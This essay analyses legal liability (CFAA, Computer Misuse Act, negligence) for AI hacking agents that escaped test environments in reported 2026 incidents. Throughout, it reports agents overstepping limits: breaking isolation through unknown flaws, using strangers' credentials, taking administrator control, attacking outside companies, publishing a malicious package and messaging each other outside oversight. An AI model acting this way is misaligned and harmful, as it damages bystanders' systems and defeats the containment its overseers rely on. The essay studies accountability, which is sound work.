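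Morris launched the worm from a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide its origin. It spread by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in common services, including one for email. It checked each machine for a running copy of itself. Morris expected some administrators to fake a positive result, so he had the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check each machine, and the copies piled up until the machines crashed.

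The law at the time punished intentional access to certain computers without authorisation if it caused enough loss. Morris argued that prosecutors also had to prove that he had intended the damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that "intentionally" applied to the access and not to the damage. Morris received probation, community service and a fine.

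Congress has since rewritten the damage offences, but (a)(5)(C) still works this way. An operator who deliberately sends an agent into a stranger's machine therefore cannot escape liability by showing that the agent did more harm than the operator expected.

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's note on the summer's incidents, cites *Morris* alongside *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021). In *Bowen*, Porsche's remote software update unintentionally damaged a car's system, and the court found that the owner had adequately alleged intent. But both defendants meant to reach the machines involved. Porsche chose to send the update to its customers' cars, and Morris chose to send his program to other people's computers.

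### A scan that impaired nothing

*Moulton v. VC3* (2000) is the best-known American ruling on port scanning. Scott Moulton maintained a Georgia county's emergency-call system. He scanned the connected systems because he was worried about the security of a new connection to a police department, and the scan reached a server belonging to another contractor, VC3. He stopped when VC3 complained. Police later arrested him, and VC3 brought a CFAA claim against him in the civil case that followed.

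The court rejected the claim. The scan had not impaired VC3's network or made any information unavailable, and the court did not count as damage the time VC3 had spent investigating.

The second part of that ruling has been less useful to defendants since 2001, when Congress added a definition of loss that includes the cost of responding to an offence. The cost of an administrator's time reviewing logs can therefore count towards the $5,000 threshold, but only if there was an offence to respond to. A scan that only identifies open ports still causes no damage and is hard to describe as entering a computer.

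A scan that freezes a factory controller causes damage, but the claim could still fail. Two of the three damage offences require access, and the third requires an intention to cause the damage, so an operator who crashes a controller by accident may not have committed any of them. The British position is less certain, because section 1 does not require anyone to succeed in gaining access. A scan could be enough if the person running it intended to use the results to gain unauthorised access.

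### What authorisation means

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was entitled to search for his work. Police policy forbade this use, but the Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Under this rule, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) summarises it, people exceed their authorisation when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as restricted files or folders, but not when they use information they are allowed to obtain for an improper purpose.

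The Court described authorisation as a gate that is either up or down. A password is clearly such a gate, but the Court did not decide whether other restrictions count, as Wu (2026) notes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*. An acceptable-use policy may therefore forbid something without making it a federal crime.

Hugging Face restricted access to its systems, and the agents got past those restrictions by using stolen credentials and exploiting previously unknown flaws. By contrast, anyone could edit the wiki on which OpenAI's agents left messages. Lawyers could argue either way about whether access to the Modal customer's exposed application was authorised. The application was arguably open to anyone, because it required no login. However, the court in *Morris* treated access as unauthorised partly because the worm had used open services in ways unrelated to their intended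 function, and the customer presumably did not set up the application as a base for attacking other companies.

A bystander can remove much of the doubt by telling the operator to keep out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that once Facebook had told a company to stop, the company needed permission from Facebook as well as from Facebook's users. An operator told to stop would also find it hard to claim it did not know its access was unauthorised.

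### Agents that act for users: Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to AI agents. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site, tried to block it, and sued when Perplexity continued. Perplexity had declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and stop the agent's traffic. In March a trial court ordered Perplexity to stop, but the appeals court reversed that order.

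The ruling depends on how the agent works. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the user's browser fetches a page from Amazon, and the agent takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers. Those servers never contact Amazon's; they send back an instruction, which the agent carries out in the user's browser.

Amazon argued that Perplexity was nevertheless responsible, because its servers directed the agent inside customers' password-protected accounts. The court disagreed. Following *Van Buren*, it took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and it found that the user had entered Amazon's system with the agent's help. The agent could not have accessed Amazon either, because the statute punishes "whoever" gains access and the agent "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

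The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports the court's concern that Amazon's reading could criminalise ordinary users who had helped Perplexity gain access. The same words govern civil claims, so lenity makes it harder for bystanders to sue as well as for prosecutors to convict.

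The decision is narrow. It concerned a temporary order at an early stage of the case, and ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the access was authorised or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. The court also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could be the one gaining access. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI."

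Amazon petitioned the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (quoted in MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The ruling could protect developers but expose people who run agents at home to liability. Many home agents work similarly to Comet. The program runs on a student's laptop and contacts other machines from there, while a model on the developer's servers decides what to do next. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the student, not the developer, accesses those machines. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the decision means for users if Perplexity is not responsible. Comet's users at least had their own Amazon accounts,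 but a student whose agent enters a stranger's server has no permission at all, so the student's main remaining defence is lack of intent.

The distinction between user and developer is less useful for the 2026 tests. OpenAI was both developer and operator, so there was no separate user. In Anthropic's July incidents, Irregular built the environment containing the machines that contacted the victims, while Anthropic's model chose the commands. It is unclear from the ruling who gained access in that arrangement.

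Wu proposes asking whom the agent was acting for instead of which computer sent the traffic. An agent that follows its user's directions would be presumed to have that user's authorisation, unless its developer used the access for the developer's own purposes. This test works well for shopping but not for an agent that does things nobody directed it to do. When Anthropic's research model attacked strangers' machines, nobody had directed it to, and it was not serving a separate purpose of Anthropic's either.

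### Did anyone intend the access?

No court has decided how to establish intent when an AI system, rather than a person, causes an intrusion. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* states the obvious defence, which is that the CFAA requires intent and no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face.

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asked why OpenAI was not facing charges and how its case differed from the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab". A reader replied that prosecutors had been able to prove Morris's intent, whereas OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness.

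The reader is right on the point that decided *Morris*. Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, and only the speed of its spread surprised him. OpenAI wanted its agents to attack practice targets inside a closed environment, so the break-in at Hugging Face went against its plan. The comparison with *Morris* suits the Carna botnet much better, since its creator deliberately logged in to strangers' devices. It would also suit an operator who told an agent to find out how many of the neighbours' cameras still had default passwords.

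Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) separates the cases by what the user asked for. If a user tells an agent to break in, the agent is the instrument of the crime. If an agent does something that nobody intended or could have expected, criminal intent is very hard to prove. Broad requests, such as telling a capable hacking agent to get a competitor's price list, fall between the two. In those cases, a court might ask whether the intrusion was so foreseeable that the user knowingly took part in it.

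British law leads to a similar result. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that section 1 requires intent to secure unauthorised access, which does not appear to have existed. Recklessness about impairment is enough under section 3, but an operator who believes the agent is attacking only a practice server does not know that the agent is doing anything unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the law where people recklessly or negligently release a dangerous system.

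The defence weakens once the operator learns of the intrusion. English law has a close parallel in *R v Miller* (1983), in which a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find the mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger by accident and then done nothing about it. By the same reasoning, an operator who knowingly leaves an intruding agent running could be guilty even if the first entry was unintended. The argument is untested for computer misuse, but it gives operators a good reason to stop a run as soon as they learn of a problem.

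### Is launching a risky task enough?

Cohen and colleagues argue that a company could be liable under (a)(5)(B) if it disables a powerful model's safeguards, gives the model hacking tasks and leaves it some connection to outside networks. They reason that such a company consciously ignores a known risk.

There is some evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the blogger seldo points to the paper, co-written by OpenAI staff, that introduced ExploitGym. In its experiments, GPT-5.5 captured 210 hidden strings, but 90 did not count because it had obtained them through flaws it had not been assigned. This shows that agents take unexpected routes to a solution, but not that they will attack another company. The warning signs that OpenAI missed in the weeks before the attack may be better evidence.

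In *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, the legal news site Above the Law instead sees no criminal recklessness, because developers routinely remove safeguards for such tests and OpenAI had tried to contain this one. Routine practice is a weak excuse if the whole industry has been careless, but the attempt at containment does count in OpenAI's favour. AISI would find it harder to argue that it had attempted containment, since it opened the connection on purpose.

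A company that is reckless about whether its agent will break into a stranger's computer may not have committed the offence in (a)(5)(B). The recklessness in that provision concerns the damage, and the prosecution must still prove that the access was intentional. Cohen and colleagues' theory therefore needs another way to establish intent.

Courts might find intent based on what a person knew, since they often treat people as intending a result they knew was practically certain to follow, even if they did not want it. A single run would rarely meet this test. But at the rate seen in AISI's exercise, a batch of 200 independent runs would almost certainly include at least one unsanctioned action.

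A prosecutor might therefore argue that the operator intended the harm when it launched the whole batch. But almost any large activity causes some predictable harm. A company that builds a long tunnel can be nearly sure that a worker will get hurt, yet lawyers do not usually say it intends the injury. The argument would be stronger if the operator knew which system was at risk, for example because earlier runs had attacked the same company.

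Alston & Bird thinks wilful blindness could also matter for organisations that avoid asking how their agents get results. American courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very likely and deliberately avoided confirming it. An organisation might meet that test if it saw connections to unfamiliar companies in its logs and ordered staff not to read the transcripts, but not if it just forgot to test a network setting. Wilful blindness would only establish knowledge, and a court would still have to decide whether knowledge was enough for an offence that requires intentional access.

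### Can a company know what its agent knows?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that it was an unrelated company, and one noted that the attack was arguably unauthorised. If the law treated those thoughts as OpenAI's, intent would be easy to prove. Above the Law cites an argument by the legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay that courts should judge intent by how a system functions, without deciding whether it has a mind. By that standard, the agents were plainly seeking access to Hugging Face's servers.

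A company can be held responsible for the intent of people other than its directors. In the United States, it can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Courts have sometimes treated the combined knowledge of several employees as the company's own. An AI agent that hacks a system to get a better test score might seem to fit the same pattern.

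An employee, though, is a person who can commit the offence, and the company's guilt derives from the employee's. If an AI agent is a tool, as the Ninth Circuit has said, there is no guilty individual from whom the company's guilt can derive. Wu reaches the same conclusion from agency law, which treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, and argues that the intent must belong to a human principal. English law is an even less promising route to corporate guilt, because it has traditionally looked for a guilty mind in somebody senior enough to represent the company.

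Attribution also raises practical problems. Opus 4.7 usually wrote both that its target was real and that it had permission, so a court would have to decide which statement represented the company's knowledge. Attribution would also punish a developer more heavily when its model recorded that something was wrong. Developers would then have a reason to train models to keep such warnings out of the transcript, where monitors and investigators need them.

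It is better to use the agent's transcript as evidence of what people knew. If an agent wrote at noon that it had entered a real company's systems and an engineer read this at one o'clock, the engineer knew about the entry from then on, and a court can attribute that knowledge to the engineer's employer in the ordinary way.

The case for an unauthorised-access offence is weak if a person set a bounded task and did not know the agent had gone beyond it, even if the precautions were poor. The case is much stronger if the person chose the outside target, ignored a system owner's demand to stop or knowingly let an intrusion continue. A bystander who cannot prove any of these needs a claim that does not depend on intent, such as negligence.

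### Protection for good-faith research

In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that type of system or its users safer. It does not bind state prosecutors or stop a victim from suing.

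Wiz's work on Cosmos DB fits this description well, because the company queried its own database and reported the flaw to Microsoft. An agent's accidental intrusion fits badly, because even if the test as a whole may serve security, the agent did not enter the third party's system to make it safer, and nobody designed the entry to avoid harm. A developer would do better to rely on its lack of intent than on this policy.

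An executive order of June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA enforcement against people who use AI to break into computers, including those who employ agents to take data for an unlawful purpose, but it does not change the elements of the offences. The ACLU warned in its *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in support of Perplexity, that a broad reading of the CFAA would discourage research and journalism. This is a strong reason not to stretch "intentionally" to cover careless testing, since the same reading would apply to students and reporters with far less money for lawyers.

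Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no special defence for security researchers, so someone who enters a system without permission to expose a flaw can commit the section 1 offence despite good motives. The government began reviewing the Act in 2021. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers who find and report weaknesses within certain safeguards.

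Such a defence would do little for the operator of a runaway agent, who usually doesn't need it if nobody intended the access, and nothing for the bystander. Closing the gap that Mishcon de Reya describes would require a new offence of recklessly releasing a system that can cause serious harm. Parliament would have to define the risk carefully, because a loosely worded offence could apply to the researchers the defence is meant to protect.

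## Negligence and the duty of care

Negligence is the branch of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. A bystander who sues in negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them, and breached it. They must also show that the breach caused their loss and that courts compensate that kind of loss. They do not have to prove that anyone intended an intrusion. Legal experts cited in the Independent Tribune expect most civil suits against AI companies to depend on negligence.

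No court appears to have decided a negligence claim by a bystander harmed by an AI agent on a shared network. Lawyers therefore have to reason from older cases about barges, cut power cables and escaped young offenders. American and English courts agree on most of the relevant points, though an American bystander's chances of success vary by state.

### Duty to a stranger

Americans owe one another a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not it has a contract with them.

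The risk to the claimant must be foreseeable. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway staff helping a passenger onto a moving train knocked a parcel from his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and some scales fell on a woman further along the platform. New York's highest court rejected her claim because nothing about the parcel suggested that it endangered her. Harm to a stranger on the internet is easier to foresee, even though the stranger may be thousands of miles from the agent's operator. Anyone who connects a hacking agent to the open internet should know that it can reach every public address. The operator can't predict whose system the agent will reach, but the claimant only has to belong to a group at foreseeable risk.

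English courts start from *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), which requires reasonable care towards people whom one's acts are likely to affect closely and directly. Someone whose own act foreseeably injures another person or damages their property normally owes that person a duty of care. A student whose agent ruins a flatmate's storage drive would struggle to deny owing the flatmate such a duty.

English courts rarely hold people liable for failing to prevent harm by somebody else, but they make an exception for those who control the wrongdoer. This exception could matter if an operator argues that it merely failed to stop its agent. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders camping on an island under supervision slipped away at night and damaged a yacht while their officers slept. The House of Lords held that the officers could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, because they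 controlled the offenders and an escape was very likely to harm boats nearby.

The situation clearly resembles a test environment, though physical distance matters little online. Hugging Face was "nearby" because its site was a likely place to look for the test's answers. The comparison may also be too generous to the operator. The offenders made their own choices, while an agent is software that the operator started, so a court could treat the intrusion as the result of the operator's own act.

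A parent or landlord who only supplies the connection is much less likely to be liable than the person who started the agent. They probably owe outsiders no duty of care until they learn what the agent is doing.

### What OpenAI could have foreseen

Foreseeability matters to breach as well as duty, because nobody has to guard against a danger they had no reason to expect. OpenAI's technical report describes two months of trouble before its agents entered Hugging Face:

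| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did or knew |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to break through an internal software service during training; one used a stranger's exposed credential to search Hugging Face for a file | It reports no response at the time |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in the service | Around this time, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and some forbidden internet access |
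| 27 June | Scanned ports inside the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it |
| 7 July | | It resumed cyber tests after making repairs |

Also on 26 May, agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay for internet traffic there. OpenAI has found no evidence linking that activity to the July attack, but agents had used strangers' credentials on the same company's site before the attack.

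A court would separate what staff knew at the time from what OpenAI later found in its records. Staff knew about at least three of these events as they happened. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages by early July. That is a weak defence, because a court can ask whether a reasonable company would have made sure its responders passed on what they knew.

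OpenAI's repairs give it a better argument. It took the service offline, withdrew the shared password and reported the flaw to the software's maker, and the agents then escaped through a different, previously unknown flaw. But a defendant can be liable without having foreseen exactly how an accident would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy was burned when a lamp fell in and caused an unexpected explosion. The defendant was still liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could be liable if it should have expected its agents to find another way out. Its decision to resume testing two days after discovering the takeover is the hardest part of its conduct to defend.

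The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, calls the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these allegations. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition. A negligence claimant would want much of the same evidence. The dates of the 80 incidents would matter, since incidents after the July attack could not have warned OpenAI of it.

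Published research had also shown agents departing from their assigned methods. In May, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reported experiments in which each agent received a known software flaw and had to turn it into a working attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 hidden strings but used the assigned flaw for only 157. When agents didn't use the assigned flaw, they usually switched to a more useful one nearby. More rarely, an agent decided that the assigned flaw was unusable and searched for an entirely new way in. *ExploitGym* also warned that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI's agents later concentrated their messages on tasks that no model had solved.

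Two of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI and two at Anthropic, so neither company could easily claim not to have known about its results. The agents in the paper attacked only practice targets, so the results are much stronger evidence against OpenAI, whose own agents had already left the test network, than against a small firm that had only read the paper.

### Breach and the Hand formula

A person can take a risk without being negligent. Fathom, an AI policy organisation, gives the example of driving at night, which is risky but acceptable, unlike driving far above the speed limit at night on a winding residential road. To decide whether taking a risk was negligent, courts consider how likely the harm was, how serious it would be and how burdensome it would have been to prevent.

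The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore:

B < P × L

B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution costs less than the expected loss it would prevent, failing to take it is negligent.

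Anthropic's July count was six break-ins in 141,006 runs, which puts P at about 0.0043%. Nobody has published the victims' losses, so any value for L is an assumption. If each harmful run costs its victims $250,000, the expected loss is $250,000 × 6 ÷ 141,006, or about $10.64 a run, and the total over all the runs is $1.5 million.

| Assumed loss per harmful run | Expected loss per run | Expected loss over 141,006 runs |
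|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $0.21 | $30,000 |
| $250,000 | $10.64 | $1.5 million |
| $5 million | $212.76 | $30 million |

Suppose that blocking outside connections and checking that the block worked would have cost $200,000 for the whole programme. The precaution is then worth taking if the average loss exceeds about $33,000, so leaving it out is negligent if the average loss is $250,000 but not if it is $5,000. Paying people to watch every run, at an assumed $50 a run, would cost about $7 million, which the formula would justify only if the average loss exceeded about $1.2 million. An agent that disrupted a hospital could easily cause a loss of that size.

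These sums are based on the assumption that the precaution would have prevented all six break-ins. A better name check would have prevented only four, but it costs so little that leaving it out could still be negligent.

The rate of six in 141,006 is a minimum, because Anthropic's first search missed the January intrusion and the six runs include only successful break-ins, not scans or failed attempts. The probability of harm, P, is also considerably higher for an agent that is stuck and has an open connection.

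The assumed loss, on the other hand, may be too high. Four of the six runs hit the same company, and a fourth break-in probably adds less damage than the first. Counting $250,000 once for each of the three companies halves the expected loss to $750,000, which is still well above the assumed price of the block.

Nobody had these figures before the incidents, and a court should judge operators on what they could have known. But even a rough guess at the danger would have justified precautions that took very little effort, such as testing the isolation. A claimant would certainly quote Anthropic's statement that both it and its contractor could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

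English judges weigh the same factors without a formula. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball struck a woman outside the ground. Players had hit balls into the road only about six times in about thirty years, and the House of Lords found no negligence because the risk was so small. But in *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966), the Privy Council held that a ship's engineer should have stopped an oil leak, even though the risk of a serious fire was small, because he could have done so at no expense. Anthropic's open connection resembles the oil leak more than the cricket match, because closing it would have been easy and the tests did not need it.

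The Compensation Act 2006 also allows courts in England and Wales to consider whether requiring a precaution would discourage a desirable activity, and testing dangerous models is one. The provision helps AISI, which opened its connection to make its test realistic, more than it helps Anthropic, which had intended its test machines to be offline.

When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default misuse filters back on, the filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and the model made no progress towards an attack in the rest. Seldo expects any negligence claimant to point out that OpenAI helped publish this result in May and ran its July tests without the filters. The usual reply is that a car maker may remove the brakes for a crash test. That is a fair reason for turning off filters that would make the test useless, but a developer that does so also needs very strong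 containment to protect third parties.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, sees a danger in relying on lawsuits here, because society depends heavily on AI developers to discover the risks of their own models. A developer that studies its agents' misbehaviour creates evidence that it could foresee the next incident, which gives it a reason not to investigate. Courts can reduce that incentive by also asking what a careful developer would have found out, so that a developer doesn't limit its liability by failing to investigate.

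### Common practice as a defence

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit singled out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A defendant in a negligence case might similarly argue that it tested its models as everyone else did.

*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is the leading American authority that following common practice is not a complete defence. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank a barge from each tow. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs had taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers, which most tug owners did not supply. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is often reasonable but wrote that "a whole calling may have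 unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, and that courts have the final word on what care requires.

The receivers were cheap and already on sale. OpenAI's own products included a comparable safeguard, in which a second model reviews risky commands before they run. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. OpenAI did not know this before the attack, but it did know about the system, which it already offered to customers.

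English courts take a similar view. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), a case about an employer's duty to its workers, the judge said that an employer who follows general practice has normally met that duty, unless the practice is clearly bad in light of common sense or new knowledge.

Industry custom deserves some weight because the people who do a job usually know which precautions are worthwhile. It deserves less when a few competitors set it under pressure to release models quickly and third parties bear much of the risk. Custom can also help a claimant. Anthropic now requires partners running its riskiest tests to block outside connections, and the Australian Signals Directorate has published guidance on such tests, so an operator that neither blocks outside connections nor follows the guidance will have trouble arguing that its methods are normal.

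A bystander still has to prove what the operator did wrong, and the operator usually holds the evidence. Ramakrishnan proposes borrowing the malfunction doctrine from product liability law. Under that doctrine, a claimant whose new car catches fire may be able to use the fire itself as evidence of a defect, without identifying the faulty part. A similar rule for AI models would help bystanders whose only evidence is a server log.

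### The agent's own choices

A claimant must normally show that the harm would not have happened but for the breach. This is fairly easy in Anthropic's cases, because a closed connection would have prevented the contact. Hugging Face would have to choose more carefully which breach to allege against OpenAI. Stopping one run on 27 June might have achieved little, since other agents carried out the attack two weeks later. Suspending all cyber tests until OpenAI had rebuilt the isolation would very probably have prevented the attack.

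The operator may then argue that the agent caused the harm, not the company. California has ruled out the simplest version of this argument. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, added by AB 316 and in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by asserting that it "autonomously caused the harm". *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) shows that the bill's author was thinking of chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves, but the wording also covers hacking agents.

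The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow but targeted. The ban does not make anyone automatically liable, and it expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. OpenAI could not escape liability in a California court just by saying that its agents acted by themselves. It could still argue that no reasonable company would have expected them to break through the isolation, and the claimant would have to rebut that by pointing to the warnings of May and June.

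AB 316 refers to the fault of any other "person or entity", so on a natural reading, a jury could assign part of the blame to a contractor or a victim but none to the model. If a jury could blame the model for 40% of a loss, nobody would pay that 40%.

English law has no equivalent statute, but the courts would probably reach a similar result. A free, deliberate and informed intervening act by another person most clearly relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability, but an AI agent is not a person in law. Even a human's intervention may not relieve a defendant whose duty was to guard against it.

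### The bystander's own carelessness

In the July incidents, Anthropic's agents exploited weak passwords and entry points that required no login. An operator would naturally argue that the owners of the affected systems should bear part of the loss. California's basic negligence statute, quoted in the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 316, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person's own carelessness contributed.

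How much a victim's own carelessness reduces its damages depends heavily on the jurisdiction. Suppose a firm loses $100,000 and a court finds it 20% at fault for using a weak password. It would recover $80,000 in California, and an English court would make a similar reduction. It would generally recover nothing in Virginia, which still follows the old rule that any contributing fault defeats a negligence claim. If the firm were 60% at fault, it would recover $40,000 in California but nothing in Texas, which bars claims by anyone more than half at fault.

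A victim's weak password should usually count for a modest share of the fault, because the victim mainly endangered their own system, while the operator released an agent that could attack anyone's. The victim's size and business also matter, since a court can expect more of a security company than of a café. Hugging Face should not lose damages because some of its users left their credentials in public, unless its own carelessness also contributed.

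### Purely financial loss

Negligence law protects people and property much more readily than money. *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) is the standard English example. Contractors carelessly cut a power cable, and a factory had to remove metal from a furnace before it solidified. The Court of Appeal awarded £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the profit the factory would have made on it. It refused a further £1,767 in lost profit on four melts that the power cut prevented. Lawyers call this pure economic loss because it did not result from damage to the factory's property.

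California follows a similar rule. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak from a storage facility drove thousands of residents from their homes. Local businesses lost customers, but the state's Supreme Court refused to let them recover purely financial losses in negligence. Claimants with a special relationship to the defendant may still recover, but a stranger on the internet will seldom have one.

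If an agent's scan froze the controls of a chip factory and ruined silicon wafers, the owner could claim for the wafers and the profit on them. A company whose database an agent had copied would probably find it harder to recover its losses. Its machines would still work and it would still have its data, so a court might class much of the cost of investigators and lost staff time as pure economic loss.

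Deleted or altered data fall in between, because courts disagree about whether data count as property. In *R v Whiteley* (1991), an English court upheld the criminal-damage conviction of a hacker who had altered files on the university network Janet, reasoning that he had changed the magnetic particles on the disks. Parliament had by then changed the criminal law so that altering data is criminal damage only if it impairs the physical condition of the computer or disk. In an insurance dispute, *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire Insurance* (2003), a California appeals court held that losing a database was not a direct physical loss. A defendant could cite both cases, though neither decides what a negligence claimant can recover.

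A company can therefore be unable to recover the cost of responding to an intrusion. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act counts that cost as a loss but requires intent, while a negligence claim, which does not require intent, may not cover it. The people whose messages an agent copied face a similar problem, because distress without a recognised psychiatric illness is not normally enough for a negligence claim in England. They may have a better claim under data-protection law.

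The rule against recovering financial loss sensibly prevents one careless act from producing claims far out of proportion to the fault. If an agent took a large cloud platform offline for a day, for example, thousands of businesses might lose sales. That concern does not apply to the owner of the machine the agent entered, who is a single claimant with a limited repair bill. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. A break-in with stolen credentials fits that description well. Courts could let the system's owner recover investigation and repair costs while still rejecting claims from everyone else who lost business as a result.

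A scan rarely supports a claim under either approach unless it breaks something. It normally damages nothing, and the afternoon an administrator spends checking the logs is a small financial loss. *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) supports the same conclusion, although it concerned trespass to property and not negligence. A former employee had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff. The California Supreme Court held that the time staff spent on them was not an injury to Intel's computers, which had worked normally throughout.

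### Laboratory and contractor

When several companies take part in a test, each owes its own duty. *AI liability enters the real world*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, predicts that disputes will rarely be about whether anyone is liable, and more often about who in the chain is liable. *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), by the law firm Clyde & Co, expects responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control the system.

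Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, according to the Independent Tribune. Anthropic attributed its own open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The difference affects liability, because a company that hires an independent contractor is not normally liable for the contractor's negligence. It is liable for its own negligence, including choosing or supervising the contractor badly. A laboratory that removes a model's filters and never checks the connection has itself been careless, regardless of what its contractor did.

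Responsibility should be divided differently from one incident to another. Irregular chose the company name that matched a real domain, so it should bear a larger share of the harm to that company. Anthropic should bear most of the loss from the malicious package that Mythos 5 published on a public registry, because it had trained the model and chosen to run it without the usual safeguards. Irregular shares responsibility for the open connection that made publication possible, but no mistake like its choice of name led the model to publish the package.

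A bystander does not normally have to work out these shares before collecting damages. Suppose a court puts the loss at $250,000 and blames the laboratory for 60% and the contractor for 40%. In England the bystander can recover the full sum from either, and the one that pays can then claim a contribution from the other. California has the same rule for financial losses such as repair bills, but each defendant pays only its own share of damages for non-financial harm such as distress. The laboratory's contract may require the contractor to cover the laboratory's losses, but that agreement does not bind the bystander.

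Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) raises a harder case, in which a business builds an agent on an open model and runs it in the cloud, and the agent harms another company. The business is the natural first defendant because it chose the agent's task and network access. A claim against the model's developer would need evidence that the developer was careless in training the model or in the warnings it supplied. A claim against the cloud provider would be harder still, unless the provider ignored a complaint.

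### Students and hobbyists

Courts do not lower the standard of care for beginners. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of an ordinary competent driver, although she was doing her best. A court could likewise hold a student running their first agent to the standard of a reasonably competent operator. Children are an exception, and courts usually compare them with other children of the same age. But many American courts apply the adult standard when a child does something normally reserved for adults, such as driving, and nobody knows whether they would treat running a hacking agent that way.

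The harm a competent operator should foresee depends on the task. Somebody who asks a popular agent to organise their holiday photographs has little reason to expect it to attack a neighbour's camera. If it did, a claim against the developer would be more likely to succeed than one against the operator. Somebody who turns off the safeguards and leaves an agent unattended on a hacking task has had ample public warning of the danger since July 2026.

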